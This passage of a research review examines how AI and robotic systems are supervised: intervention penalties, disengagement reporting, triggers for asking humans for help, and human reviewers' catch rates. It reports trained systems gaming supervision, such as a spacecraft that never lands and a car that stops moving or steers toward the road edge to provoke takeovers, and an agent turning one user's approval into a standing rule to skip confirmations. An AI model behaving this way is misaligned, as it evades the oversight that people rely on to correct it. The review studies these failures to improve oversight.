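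Robots that learn by trial and error provide some evidence about the effects of penalising human involvement. A person watches the robot and takes over when it does badly, and the training method penalises the robot for the takeover. The robot never decides whether to ask for help, but it can learn behaviour that leads to fewer takeovers.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong et al., 2023) uses this penalty as the only reward. A step that leads to an intervention scores −1 and every other step scores 0. In a simulation of a robot hand turning a pen, interventions became rarer as the success rate rose. With a real robot and a human supervisor, the method learned to fit a peg into a tight hole with 100% success after about 20 minutes of training. The robot could surpass its supervisor, because people can often recognise a mistake without being able to perform the task well. On the pen task, a simulated supervisor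 that scored about 10 out of 100 trained a robot that scored 64.

These results depend on when the supervisor intervenes. Averaged over supervisors of different skill, the pen robot scored about 78 when interventions usually followed its mistakes, but only 35 when they came at random. Real interventions fall somewhere in between. *Q-OIL* (2026) offers some evidence on this from an experiment in which eight people supervised simulated robots. They tended to step in when progress stalled, and their corrections were better than the robot's own action in only 52% to 70% of cases. A supervisor who reacts to slow progress provides little information about a robot whose progress is fast but dangerous.

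A robot can also avoid interventions without learning the task. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated spacecraft whose supervisor stopped it if it descended too fast near the ground. With Luo and colleagues' method, the craft learned to stay away from the ground and never landed. Pronovost and colleagues show that unless interventions are very informative, many policies avoid them equally well, and some of these are useless. They address this by keeping the robot close to an earlier policy that already contains some knowledge of the task.

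In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) trained a simulated car with a human supervisor, who watched it for about 50 minutes and controlled it for 27% of the steps. The car's penalty for each takeover depended on how much its action differed from the person's. Takeovers became less frequent, and the trained car reached its destination in 83% of test drives without a supervisor. When they used a flat penalty of 1 per takeover instead, the car learned not to move at all. When they removed the penalty, it learned to drive towards the edge of the road so that the person would take over. They ran each variant only once, but neither car completed a test drive.

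The successful car had 0.79 safety violations per drive, compared with 0.42 for the stationary car and 0.16 for a human expert. Although takeovers fell, the finished car was less safe than its teacher. Supervision did make training much safer, with about 30 violations in total compared with almost 2,800 for the strongest method that learned without a supervisor.

Newer work tries to stop the penalty from dominating. *Res-HIL* (2026) penalises the steps just before an intervention most heavily, since they are most likely to have caused it, and stops adding penalties after a set number of interventions in each attempt. Another approach replaces some human interventions with automatic ones. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on five tasks, including folding a towel and inserting a computer memory module. Their software monitors estimated progress and steers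 the arm back to a promising position when progress stalls.

| Training method | Share of training steps with human intervention | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Human interventions only | 34.3% | 81% |
| With an earlier method that predicts failures | 24.6% | 77% |
| With Deng and colleagues' method | 14.6% | 88% |

Both additions reduced human intervention, but only one came with a higher success rate. Each success rate is based on 100 attempts, so the differences in success are much less certain than the fall in interventions.

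The number of interventions also depends on what the robot encounters. In the road tests of *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), the takeover rate fell for the first 40,000 training steps. It jumped when the researchers introduced pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, then fell again. The earlier decline showed only that the car had adapted to simpler conditions.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that takeovers can fall while people spend more time on demonstrations, labelling and audits. It also describes safe interruptibility, an alternative to penalising interventions in which a robot learns neither to seek nor to avoid them. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that some standard learning methods already have this property. A supervisor can still intervene to protect the robot and its surroundings, without giving the robot a reason to prevent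 interventions.

### California's disengagement reports

Under rules dating from the mid-2010s, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their disengagements each year. These were cases in which the technology failed or the test driver had to take control for safety. The state published the reports, and journalists ranked companies by miles driven per disengagement. Waymo and its then rival Cruise both criticised using this figure to compare companies.

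One problem is that the score depends on where a company drives. Suppose a car needs a takeover once every 10,000 miles on highways and once every 500 miles in cities. If it drives half its miles on each, it averages about 950 miles per disengagement. If it does 90% of its driving on highways, the average rises to about 3,450, although the car is the same.

The score also gives companies a reason to discourage cautious takeovers, since a test driver who waits to see whether the car will recover may avoid adding to the count. Companies had to judge for themselves which takeovers were necessary for safety. As with the robots in training, the count could fall because the car had improved, because it had avoided difficult situations or because the supervisor had become more tolerant.

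California finalised new autonomous vehicle regulations on 28 April 2026. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes stricter requirements for permits, reporting and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a vehicle is safe enough. Companies must now report system failures, hard braking and immobilised vehicles as well as collisions, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. Hard braking and immobilised vehicles can reveal problems even when nobody takes over, so a company cannot make those numbers look better just by telling its test drivers to wait longer before taking over.

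## How can a system recognise a state that is high-stakes, irreversible or new?

Hard braking reveals a dangerous moment only after it has happened. To involve a person in time, a system needs a trigger, which is a test applied beforehand to determine whether a state falls under an oversight floor or calls for a request for help. A floor applies only in the states that its trigger picks out, and a planner that penalises requests for help asks only where it estimates that an answer could matter.

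A system needs separate tests for whether a state is high-stakes, irreversible or new to it, because states often have some of these properties without the others. Pulling out around a parked truck is dangerous and hard to reverse, but it isn't new to a delivery car that passes parked trucks every day. An unfamiliar brand of yoghurt is new to a kitchen robot, but a mistake with it would do little harm.

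### Stakes

The simplest test is to check each state against a list of dangerous places, actions or objects, such as school zones, payments or deletions, which designers write in advance. The system does not need to estimate anything while it is running, and engineers can inspect every line of the list. However, the listed items are only signs of danger, so the system can flag safe states and miss dangerous ones.

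*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives AI agents 156 short scenarios involving files, calendars, messages, purchases and code. In each, the agent can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Some scenarios combine risky-sounding words with harmless consequences, or the reverse. For example, an agent might "permanently delete" a disposable cache file or "remove" a file called thesis_final.docx. A system that checked only for alarming words would flag the first action but not the second.

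Pochampally wrote a keyword rule after seeing the scenarios, to show that a poor test can look good. The rule asks for permission whenever one of 14 risk words appears outside the user's instruction. It matched the majority view of three human annotators in 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten language models tested. But when Pochampally changed a single feature of a scenario, such as whether the action could be undone, the rule's decision changed in only 9 of 48 cases. The language models' decisions shifted in the expected direction in 22 to 34 cases.

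The alternative is to estimate the expected loss, as the planner behind the parked truck does. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of picking the wrong file, and the penalty is 1 for losing a cache file, 5,000 for losing a thesis and 2 for asking the user. The expected loss is 0.01 for the cache file and 50 for the thesis, so the agent asks only about the thesis, whatever verb the user chose. This estimate can cover cases that nobody listed, but someone still has to set the penalty for losing a thesis, and the agent has to recognise that the file is a thesis.

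### Irreversibility

An action is reversible if the system can return to the earlier state, and the lower the cost of returning, the more reversible the action is. A planner can calculate this cost by treating the earlier state as a goal and finding the lowest-cost policy that reaches it. If no route leads back, the cost is infinite. With a correct model, Rustagi and colleagues' test for dead ends would find these cases.

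The designer first has to decide what must be restored for an action to count as reversible. No action is strictly reversible, because time passes and the battery loses charge, so a trigger that required an exact return would go off at every step. A trigger that checked too little would treat sending an email as reversible because the sender can delete the sent copy, even though the recipient has already read it. Reversibility can also expire. In one of Pochampally's scenarios, the user can restore a file from the Trash for 30 days, after which moving it there is as final as deleting it.

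A system without a model can try to learn from records which changes are reversible. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes a method that Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed in 2021. If one state always comes before another in the recorded runs, the method infers that the system cannot get from the later state to the earlier one. For instance, an intact vase always comes before a broken one. The method can raise false alarms, because it would also treat a car's move as irreversible if the car could drive back round the block but never did so in the recorded runs.

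These records also require somebody to have taken the irreversible action already. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent has two untried actions and cannot tell which leads to high reward for ever and which to low reward for ever. The agent cannot learn by trial and error because the first trial settles the outcome. It needs outside information, which the paper provides through a mentor who, whenever the agent asks, shows what they would do in the current state.

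### Why a system cannot simply stop asking

Most theories of learning measure success by a sum or an average. If a system makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps, its error rate is 0.1%, which is excellent for recommending films. If each mistake could be a fatal crash, the average is the wrong measure. Plaut and colleagues therefore multiply. Let μₜ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step *t*, given that none has happened yet. The probability of getting through all *T* steps is

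μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

A system that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely. This chance is the product of the probabilities μₜ of staying safe at each step. Plaut and colleagues define the agent's regret as the mentor's chance of getting through all the steps minus the agent's. If the mentor's chance is 0.99 and the agent's is 0.37, the regret is 0.62. As the planned number of steps grows, they want both the total regret, not just the average per step, and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor to approach zero. The agent never observes μₜ, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

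Their first theorem shows that, in general, if the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question goes to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1. An agent that doesn't keep asking at a steady rate is therefore nearly certain, in the worst case, to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always avoid one.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent choose in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess in those and is wrong on about 45% of all steps. If wrong actions are as dangerous as the proof's construction allows, each adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000, and 450,000 of them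 reduce the chance of survival to about 1 in 77,000.

### Act if the state is familiar, otherwise ask

Assuming that the mentor's behaviour has some pattern avoids the negative result. The agent starts with a known set of candidate rules that includes the mentor's own, and the set must not be too flexible. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the candidate rules can produce every possible combination of answers. Suppose every candidate has the form "cross if at least *d* metres of road are visible". No such rule allows crossing at 50 metres but requires waiting at 80, so the rules cannot produce every combination for two situations, and the VC dimension is 1. In the construction used to prove the negative theorem, the VC dimension grows without limit.

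Plaut and colleagues prove that both the total regret and the rate of questions go to zero if the VC dimension is finite and the situations are not too concentrated on a few special cases. If an opponent can choose each situation to cause as much trouble as possible, their proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that even the simple rule about visible road does not meet.

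The algorithm works as follows at each step:

1. A standard learning method proposes an action, giving more weight to candidate rules that have matched the mentor's answers.
2. The agent looks for the most similar stored state in which the mentor took that same action.
3. If the distance to that state is at most a threshold ε (epsilon), the agent acts. Otherwise it asks, copies the mentor and stores the answer.
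4. Occasionally, at random, the agent also asks in order to update the learning method.

It matters that the car compares its current state only with states in which the mentor took the proposed action. Suppose the learning method proposes crossing, and the car has often been in nearly identical positions, but the mentor waited every time. The nearest state in which the mentor crossed is far from the current one, so the car asks for help.

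The rule depends on an assumption called local generalisation. If the mentor's action was safe in one state, using it in a similar state can add only a limited risk:

added risk ≤ L × distance between the two states

Here *L* is a constant that the agent does not need to know. Whenever the agent acts in a familiar state, it adds a risk of at most L × ε. If *L* is 1, ε is 0.001 and the agent takes 50 mistaken actions, the total added risk is at most 0.05. A smaller ε reduces the risk but makes more states count as unfamiliar. If ten numbers describe each state, halving ε can require up to 1,024 times as many questions to cover the space.

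Local generalisation is more demanding than it sounds. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two X-rays, one showing a 3 mm spot and the other a 3.1 mm spot. The two usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the measure of distance would have to treat them as far apart. Without local generalisation, the guarantee is impossible even for a set of rules with a finite VC dimension.

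The mentor has to be available at every step and follow a fixed policy. They need not be perfect, but the theorem only guarantees that the agent will do about as well as the mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid that application.

### Irreversible changes and rewards

The 2024 model covers only avoiding catastrophe, which a car can do by staying parked. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended it to an agent that must also earn rewards, in a world that is never reset and where its actions have permanent effects. To measure regret, they run the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting point and compare their total rewards. Many earlier definitions judged an agent only by its choices in the states it reached. By that standard, an agent that had fallen into Hell would incur no further regret,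 since every action there is equally bad.

The loss of reward over *T* steps is provably at most (T + 1) times the bound on added catastrophic risk. Roughly, a mistake that changes the future can lose the agent at most all the reward it could still have earned. The agent's average loss per step and its rate of questions therefore both go to zero. This is weaker than the result for catastrophes alone, where the total regret goes to zero.

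The share of steps on which the system may need to ask a question falls very slowly. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, the upper limit on the number of questions in T steps is T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. This limit falls to 1% of steps after 100 million steps when *n* is 1, and after 10⁴⁴ steps when *n* is 10. Real systems might need far fewer questions, and Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with recorded data would help considerably. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a state is.

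When no mentor is available, an agent can decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) analyses an agent that starts with a policy suited to familiar conditions and may abstain elsewhere. The agent can still learn if it meets familiar conditions often enough. If every situation is far from the familiar ones, it has no safe way to find out where acting would be worthwhile.

### Planning for the worst plausible case

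A system can also detect novelty by comparing the predictions of several models of the world. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), an agent assigns a probability to each of many models and updates these probabilities with experience. It then selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, and chooses the policy with the best worst case across the selected models.

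Suppose the car considers three models, with rewards between 0 and 1:

| Model | Probability | Value of crossing | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The road is clear | 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Traffic is slow | 7% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Crossing ends in disaster | 3% | 0 | 0.6 |

A planner that averages over the models gives crossing a value of 0.86, so it crosses. With β at 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers only the first two models, so the worst case for crossing is 0.7 and it also crosses. With β at 0.98, the agent must also consider the third model, which lowers the worst case for crossing to 0, so it waits.

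Cohen and Hutter's agent decides whether to ask its mentor by drawing one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and using them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent defers to the mentor. It also defers whenever every available policy has a worst-case value of 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking goes to zero.

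The main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event, the agent can consider a model that matches reality until the event occurs and then predicts no reward ever again. Past experience cannot refute this model, since the event has not occurred. As long as the model stays in the set the agent considers, the agent will not cause the event on its own initiative. Designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it, which is an advantage over a list.

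The guarantee requires a great deal of pessimism. The probability that the agent is the first to cause a given event is at most (1 − β) divided by the probability it initially assigned to the matching model of disaster. If that initial probability was one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires β to be at least 0.99999999. The method is also intractable except with very simple sets of models.

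In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers it possible to receive a large negative reward, −*L*. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below. If the only possible outcomes are a permanent reward of 1 and a permanent reward of −*L*, the mentor takes over once the probability of the second reaches 2/(*L* + 1), or 0.2% when *L* is 999.

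The expected number of these safety handovers has a fixed upper limit, however long the agent runs. The agent also hands over to its mentors at random to learn from them, at a rate that falls over time. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that no computer can run the full method and that it blocks both harmless and dangerous novelty. The agent may never achieve a good result that requires doing something no mentor has ever done.

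### Asking within a budget

Practical systems use rougher measures. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) trains a robot to imitate a person and to request human control in new or risky states. To measure novelty, it trains several policies on different samples of the person's demonstrations. The more the policies' proposed movements differ, the less likely it is that the demonstrations included similar states. To measure risk, it trains another model to estimate the chance of completing the task from the current state.

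The two tests detect different problems. In one simulated task, a robot arm must pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. The robot may have encountered the ring wedged against the cylinder many times, so the state is not new, but the attempt is still likely to fail. In an unfamiliar position, the risk model has no relevant data, so only the novelty test is useful.

The supervisor chooses how often the robot may ask. With a budget of 1%, the method sets each threshold so that 1% of the states the robot has visited lie above it. In the ring task, the robot switched to human control because of novelty in 1.15% of steps and because of risk in 0.79%. Removing either test made it less successful:

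| How the robot or person decided on a handover | Success without help after training | Success with help available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty or risk | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| Novelty only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| Risk only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| The person watched and chose when to step in | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to play a card-matching game while supervising three simulated robots. With both tests, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 for the best alternatives, and the participants found more pairs of cards. A physical robot using the method successfully routed a cable around pegs in 12 of 15 attempts without help and in all 15 with help.

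A budget makes the trigger relative, however, because the robot asks about the most unusual and riskiest 1% of states, whatever the actual danger. If 5% of states are dangerous, even a perfect ranking with a 1% budget leaves four-fifths of the dangerous ones unflagged. If none are dangerous, the robot still interrupts people. After a move to a new warehouse, many more states may exceed the old thresholds, but recalculating the thresholds from the new states would bring requests back to about 1% even if the new warehouse were more dangerous. A budget suits a team with limited time. An oversight floor would require setting the threshold first and then finding enough people to handle the requests.

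### A guaranteed average

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method that lets a user set how often a robot should succeed and is designed to reach that rate with as little help as possible. A language model proposes several next steps, such as putting a plastic bowl or a metal bowl in the microwave, and gives each a confidence score. The robot acts if only one option scores above a cut-off, and asks for help if more than one does.

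The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into sets of answers with a known error rate. Ren and colleagues collect 400 example situations with their correct answers. For each, they subtract the language model's confidence in the correct option from 1, then sort the results from lowest to highest. For a target of 85%, the basic method takes the 341st value. If that value is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.2.

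Suppose the user says "put the bowl in the microwave" and the model gives 0.6 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one. Both scores are above the cut-off, so the robot asks which bowl to use. If the user says "the plastic bowl" and that option gets 0.95, the robot goes ahead. An overconfident or badly calibrated model still meets the target because the cut-off adjusts to its errors, but the robot may have to ask more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, the rate of requests rose from 67% to 86%.

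In kitchen trials, the robot using KnowNo chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. When it never asked for help, it chose a correct plan 62% of the time. A simpler method, which added options until their combined confidence reached a set level, needed help in 81% of trials to match KnowNo's 87%, while KnowNo needed it in 67%. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the plans it chooses, that its description of the scene is correct and that the person answers accurately.

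The guarantee also covers an average over situations like those in the examples, so the robot can meet it while nearly always failing in one group of states. Suppose a robot does 1,000 kitchen tasks, of which 900 are routine and 100 involve metal in a microwave. If it succeeds at 94% of the routine tasks and 4% of the others, it completes 850 tasks (846 plus 4) and meets its 85% target, but it could have put metal in the microwave as many as 96 times.

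Ren and colleagues strengthen the basic guarantee so that, with 99% confidence, it holds for the particular set of examples collected. This protects against an unlucky sample but does not guarantee a success rate for each kind of state. For long tasks, they calibrate on the least confident step in each sequence, so the guarantee applies to the whole task instead of each step separately, but it is still an average over tasks. A designer could calibrate separately for microwaves, but only after identifying them as a special case and collecting enough examples. The success rate also treats a ruined microwave and a doughnut in the wrong bowl as equal failures.

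### Language models that judge when to ask

Newer agents often leave the whole judgement to a language model. Pochampally tested how ten models responded when one feature of a scenario changed, using 12 pairs of scenarios for each feature:

| Change to the scenario | Change in how often the models acted without asking, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user had not requested the action | Down 78.3 to 100 |
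| The action could not be undone | Down 16.7 to 63.3 |
| A mistake would cost more | Down 0 to 65 |
| Other people would see the result | Between down 16.7 and up 1.7 |

All the models therefore responded to irreversibility, but the stakes had no effect on at least one. The exact figures are uncertain because 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and irreversibility also changed something else. Excluding those pairs lowered the effect of stakes on GPT-5.6 Sol from 41.7 points to 12 and raised it to 100 for Claude Opus 4.8.

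The models also did not reliably act on their own judgements. Every model asked less often when carrying out a task with tools than when judging a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in simple grid worlds, where agents often represented the relevant facts more reliably than they acted on them. An agent may therefore classify a deletion as permanent and still go ahead without asking.

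Deducting points for asking for help does not fix a model's judgement of when to ask either. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), seven models could answer a question alone or lose points by consulting an expert. All seven still consulted the expert when this guaranteed a lower score. At the highest penalty, they did so in 20.8% to 94.1% of cases, depending on the model. A planner given the same penalties would never have asked. These models asked too much, whereas many of Pochampally's acted where the annotators would have intervened, so a general instruction to ask more or less often would not correct both errors.

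Memory can weaken a trigger over time. *The Memory Trap* (2026) gives the example of an agent that warned a user that deleting a file of notes would be permanent. The user told it to handle the task and not ask. The agent then saved a note that this user preferred action without confirmation, turning an answer about one file into a general rule. A competence-aware system can make a similar mistake if it applies a single approval to too many states.

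Explicit rules worked much better. When Pochampally gave three of the models a written policy that determined the right decision, their balanced accuracy, which weights each type of case equally, was between 97.3% and 100%. This is evidence for stating the trigger rather than leaving it to the model's judgement, at least where the text contains the facts the rule depends on.

The timing of a question matters too. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) uses a mathematical model to decide when an agent should ask for confirmation during a long task. In an experiment with 48 people, confirming at intermediate steps reduced completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants strongly preferred it. Asking can therefore save time when the user catches an error before the agent builds further steps on it.

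### What the sensors miss

All of these tests rely on the system's description of the state. In an example from Basich and colleagues, a robot's sensors cannot perceive black ice. If a dry road and an icy one produce the same readings, the distance between them is zero, so a car that has driven the dry road a hundred times will classify the icy one as familiar and carry on. Its policies will agree, its risk model will give the usual estimate, and a language model's input will contain no sign of the ice.

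The theorems exclude this case by assumption. Under local generalisation, the added risk is at most *L* times the distance, so it must be zero when the distance is zero. Ice violates this condition because it adds risk without changing the readings. A more sensitive novelty detector would not help, since it would have no difference to detect. Plaut and colleagues list full observability among the assumptions they would like to relax.

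A fixed list can cover some of these cases, because the people who write it may know things that the sensors do not measure. A rule that a driver must supervise the car on any bridge when the air is below 3°C needs only a map and a thermometer. It will require supervision on icy bridges, but also on many dry ones. The rule won't help with diesel spilled on a warm afternoon. If the sensors register the spill as an ordinary wet road and it isn't on the list, the car will continue without alerting the driver.

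## Do people catch errors when a rule makes them watch?

Even if the rule works and a driver is supervising the car when it reaches the icy bridge, the driver still has to notice the ice and react in time. An oversight floor guarantees that a person is present, but its benefit depends on the catch rate, the share of the system's harmful actions that the person notices and stops. Many of the earlier calculations assumed a catch rate of 100%. In experiments it is often far lower, especially when errors are rare or the machine's advice is wrong.

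### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo, with an experimental driving system. Company rules required the trained operator in the driver's seat to watch the road, with hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake.

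The US National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last six seconds. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
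| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discards the record of her movement each time | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to plan a gradual slowdown | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 miles per hour | Starts to steer |

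Uber had added the one-second pause because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake violently. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the pause began. If the car could not avoid a crash within its braking limit, it did not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

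This left the operator as the main protection in an emergency. The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and the operator looked down towards it for nearly a third of that time, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, poor supervision of its operators and a failure to deal with automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated system inadequately, typically because it rarely fails. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB concluded from earlier research that people are very poor at watching automation for failures and get worse as failures become rarer.

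Uber's cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors seldom reviewed the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators per car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The second operator had mainly recorded unusual events, but the NTSB considered this person a second observer and a reminder to the driver to pay attention.

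The Uber crash shows that a company can formally meet a requirement for human supervision, with a licensed and trained person in the seat, while removing the technical safeguards that would have mattered when that person looked away. One crash cannot show how often Uber's operators intervened successfully.

### Following the machine's advice

Psychologists distinguish two problems that can affect anyone who oversees a machine. The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect signals the longer they watch. Automation bias, which Article 14 of the EU AI Act names, is the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less independently. It leads to omission errors, in which people do nothing because the system gave no alert, and commission errors, in which they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it (Green, 2021, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight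 of government algorithms*). Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

Commission errors are easier to study because researchers can plant wrong advice and count how many people accept it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

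| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. Good suggestions may have raised the scores in the middle column, so the gap could overstate the damage done by bad ones. A simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals avoids this problem because it also measured their accuracy without AI. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong advice lowered their accuracy significantly below that baseline. The same review reports that users defer more when an answer is harder to verify, which is discouraging for oversight of systems whose actions are hard to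 check.

More recent experiments had similar results. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that a language model's lists of possible diagnoses improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists, and that most of the gain disappeared when the model's answers were biased. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people chose three of five job candidates to interview, first without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, but people's choices mirrored the bias in the recommendations.

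### Professionals who ignored good and bad advice alike

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found something different. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

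About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which type they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no measurable difference, since participants were equally likely to follow either AI. Without any AI, they had somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians. Participants therefore failed to filter out the bias, although they did not follow the advice closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by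 always following whichever AI they had.

Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm even when it does better than the person. The incentives may have contributed to the discrimination, because the experiment paid people for picking high performers but not for being fair. Real employers may create similar incentives. The 13 participants who took part in follow-up interviews and workshops put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

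The radiologists accepted too much advice and the recruiters too little, but both groups were bad at telling good advice from bad. A catch rate alone doesn't measure this ability. A reviewer who rejects half of all proposals at random catches half of the harmful actions, but also blocks half of the harmless ones. A designer needs to know both rates to evaluate a reviewer.

### When there is rarely anything to find

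Overseers of a good system face another problem, because nearly everything they check is fine and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with a simulated baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts that when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose about fourfold. This low-prevalence effect also occurs among trained radiologists and airport security officers. Targets are very rare in North American breast screening, which finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

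The largest data set comes from a smartphone game called Airport Scanner, in which players look for illegal items in X-rayed bags. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. Of the 78 illegal items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted these only 27% of the time. For items that appeared more than 1% of the time, the detection rate was 92%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

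These figures suggest that making a system safer could make it harder to oversee. Suppose people reviewing an AI system's actions did exactly as well as these players. Out of 100,000 actions, an older system produces 1,400 harmful ones, and the reviewers miss 8% of them, or 112. A newer system produces only 140, but the reviewers miss 73% of them, or 102. Cutting harmful actions by 90% has therefore reduced the number that get past review by only about 9%. Real reviewers might do better than people playing a game on their phones, but they might also do worse, because the players knew exactly which items to look for.

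Researchers are still investigating why people miss rare targets. One explanation is that people stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on searches where a target was present either 10% or 50% of the time. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* attributes most misses of rare targets to attention drifting from the task. If this is right, making people look at the screen for longer will not help much.

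### Policies that rely on a reviewer

Many governments have made human review a condition of using algorithms. Green examined 41 policies, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, a restriction an agency can avoid by having an official approve every output. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep discretion to disagree with the algorithm. Seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", without defining the word precisely.

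Green argues that research supports none of these approaches. Officials who can overrule an algorithm often do so in the wrong cases. In several US jurisdictions, judges frequently detained defendants whom a risk assessment had recommended for release. In London, police officers judged three times as many matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct as actually were. Explaining how an algorithm reached its answer is a popular remedy, but it can increase people's trust in wrong answers.

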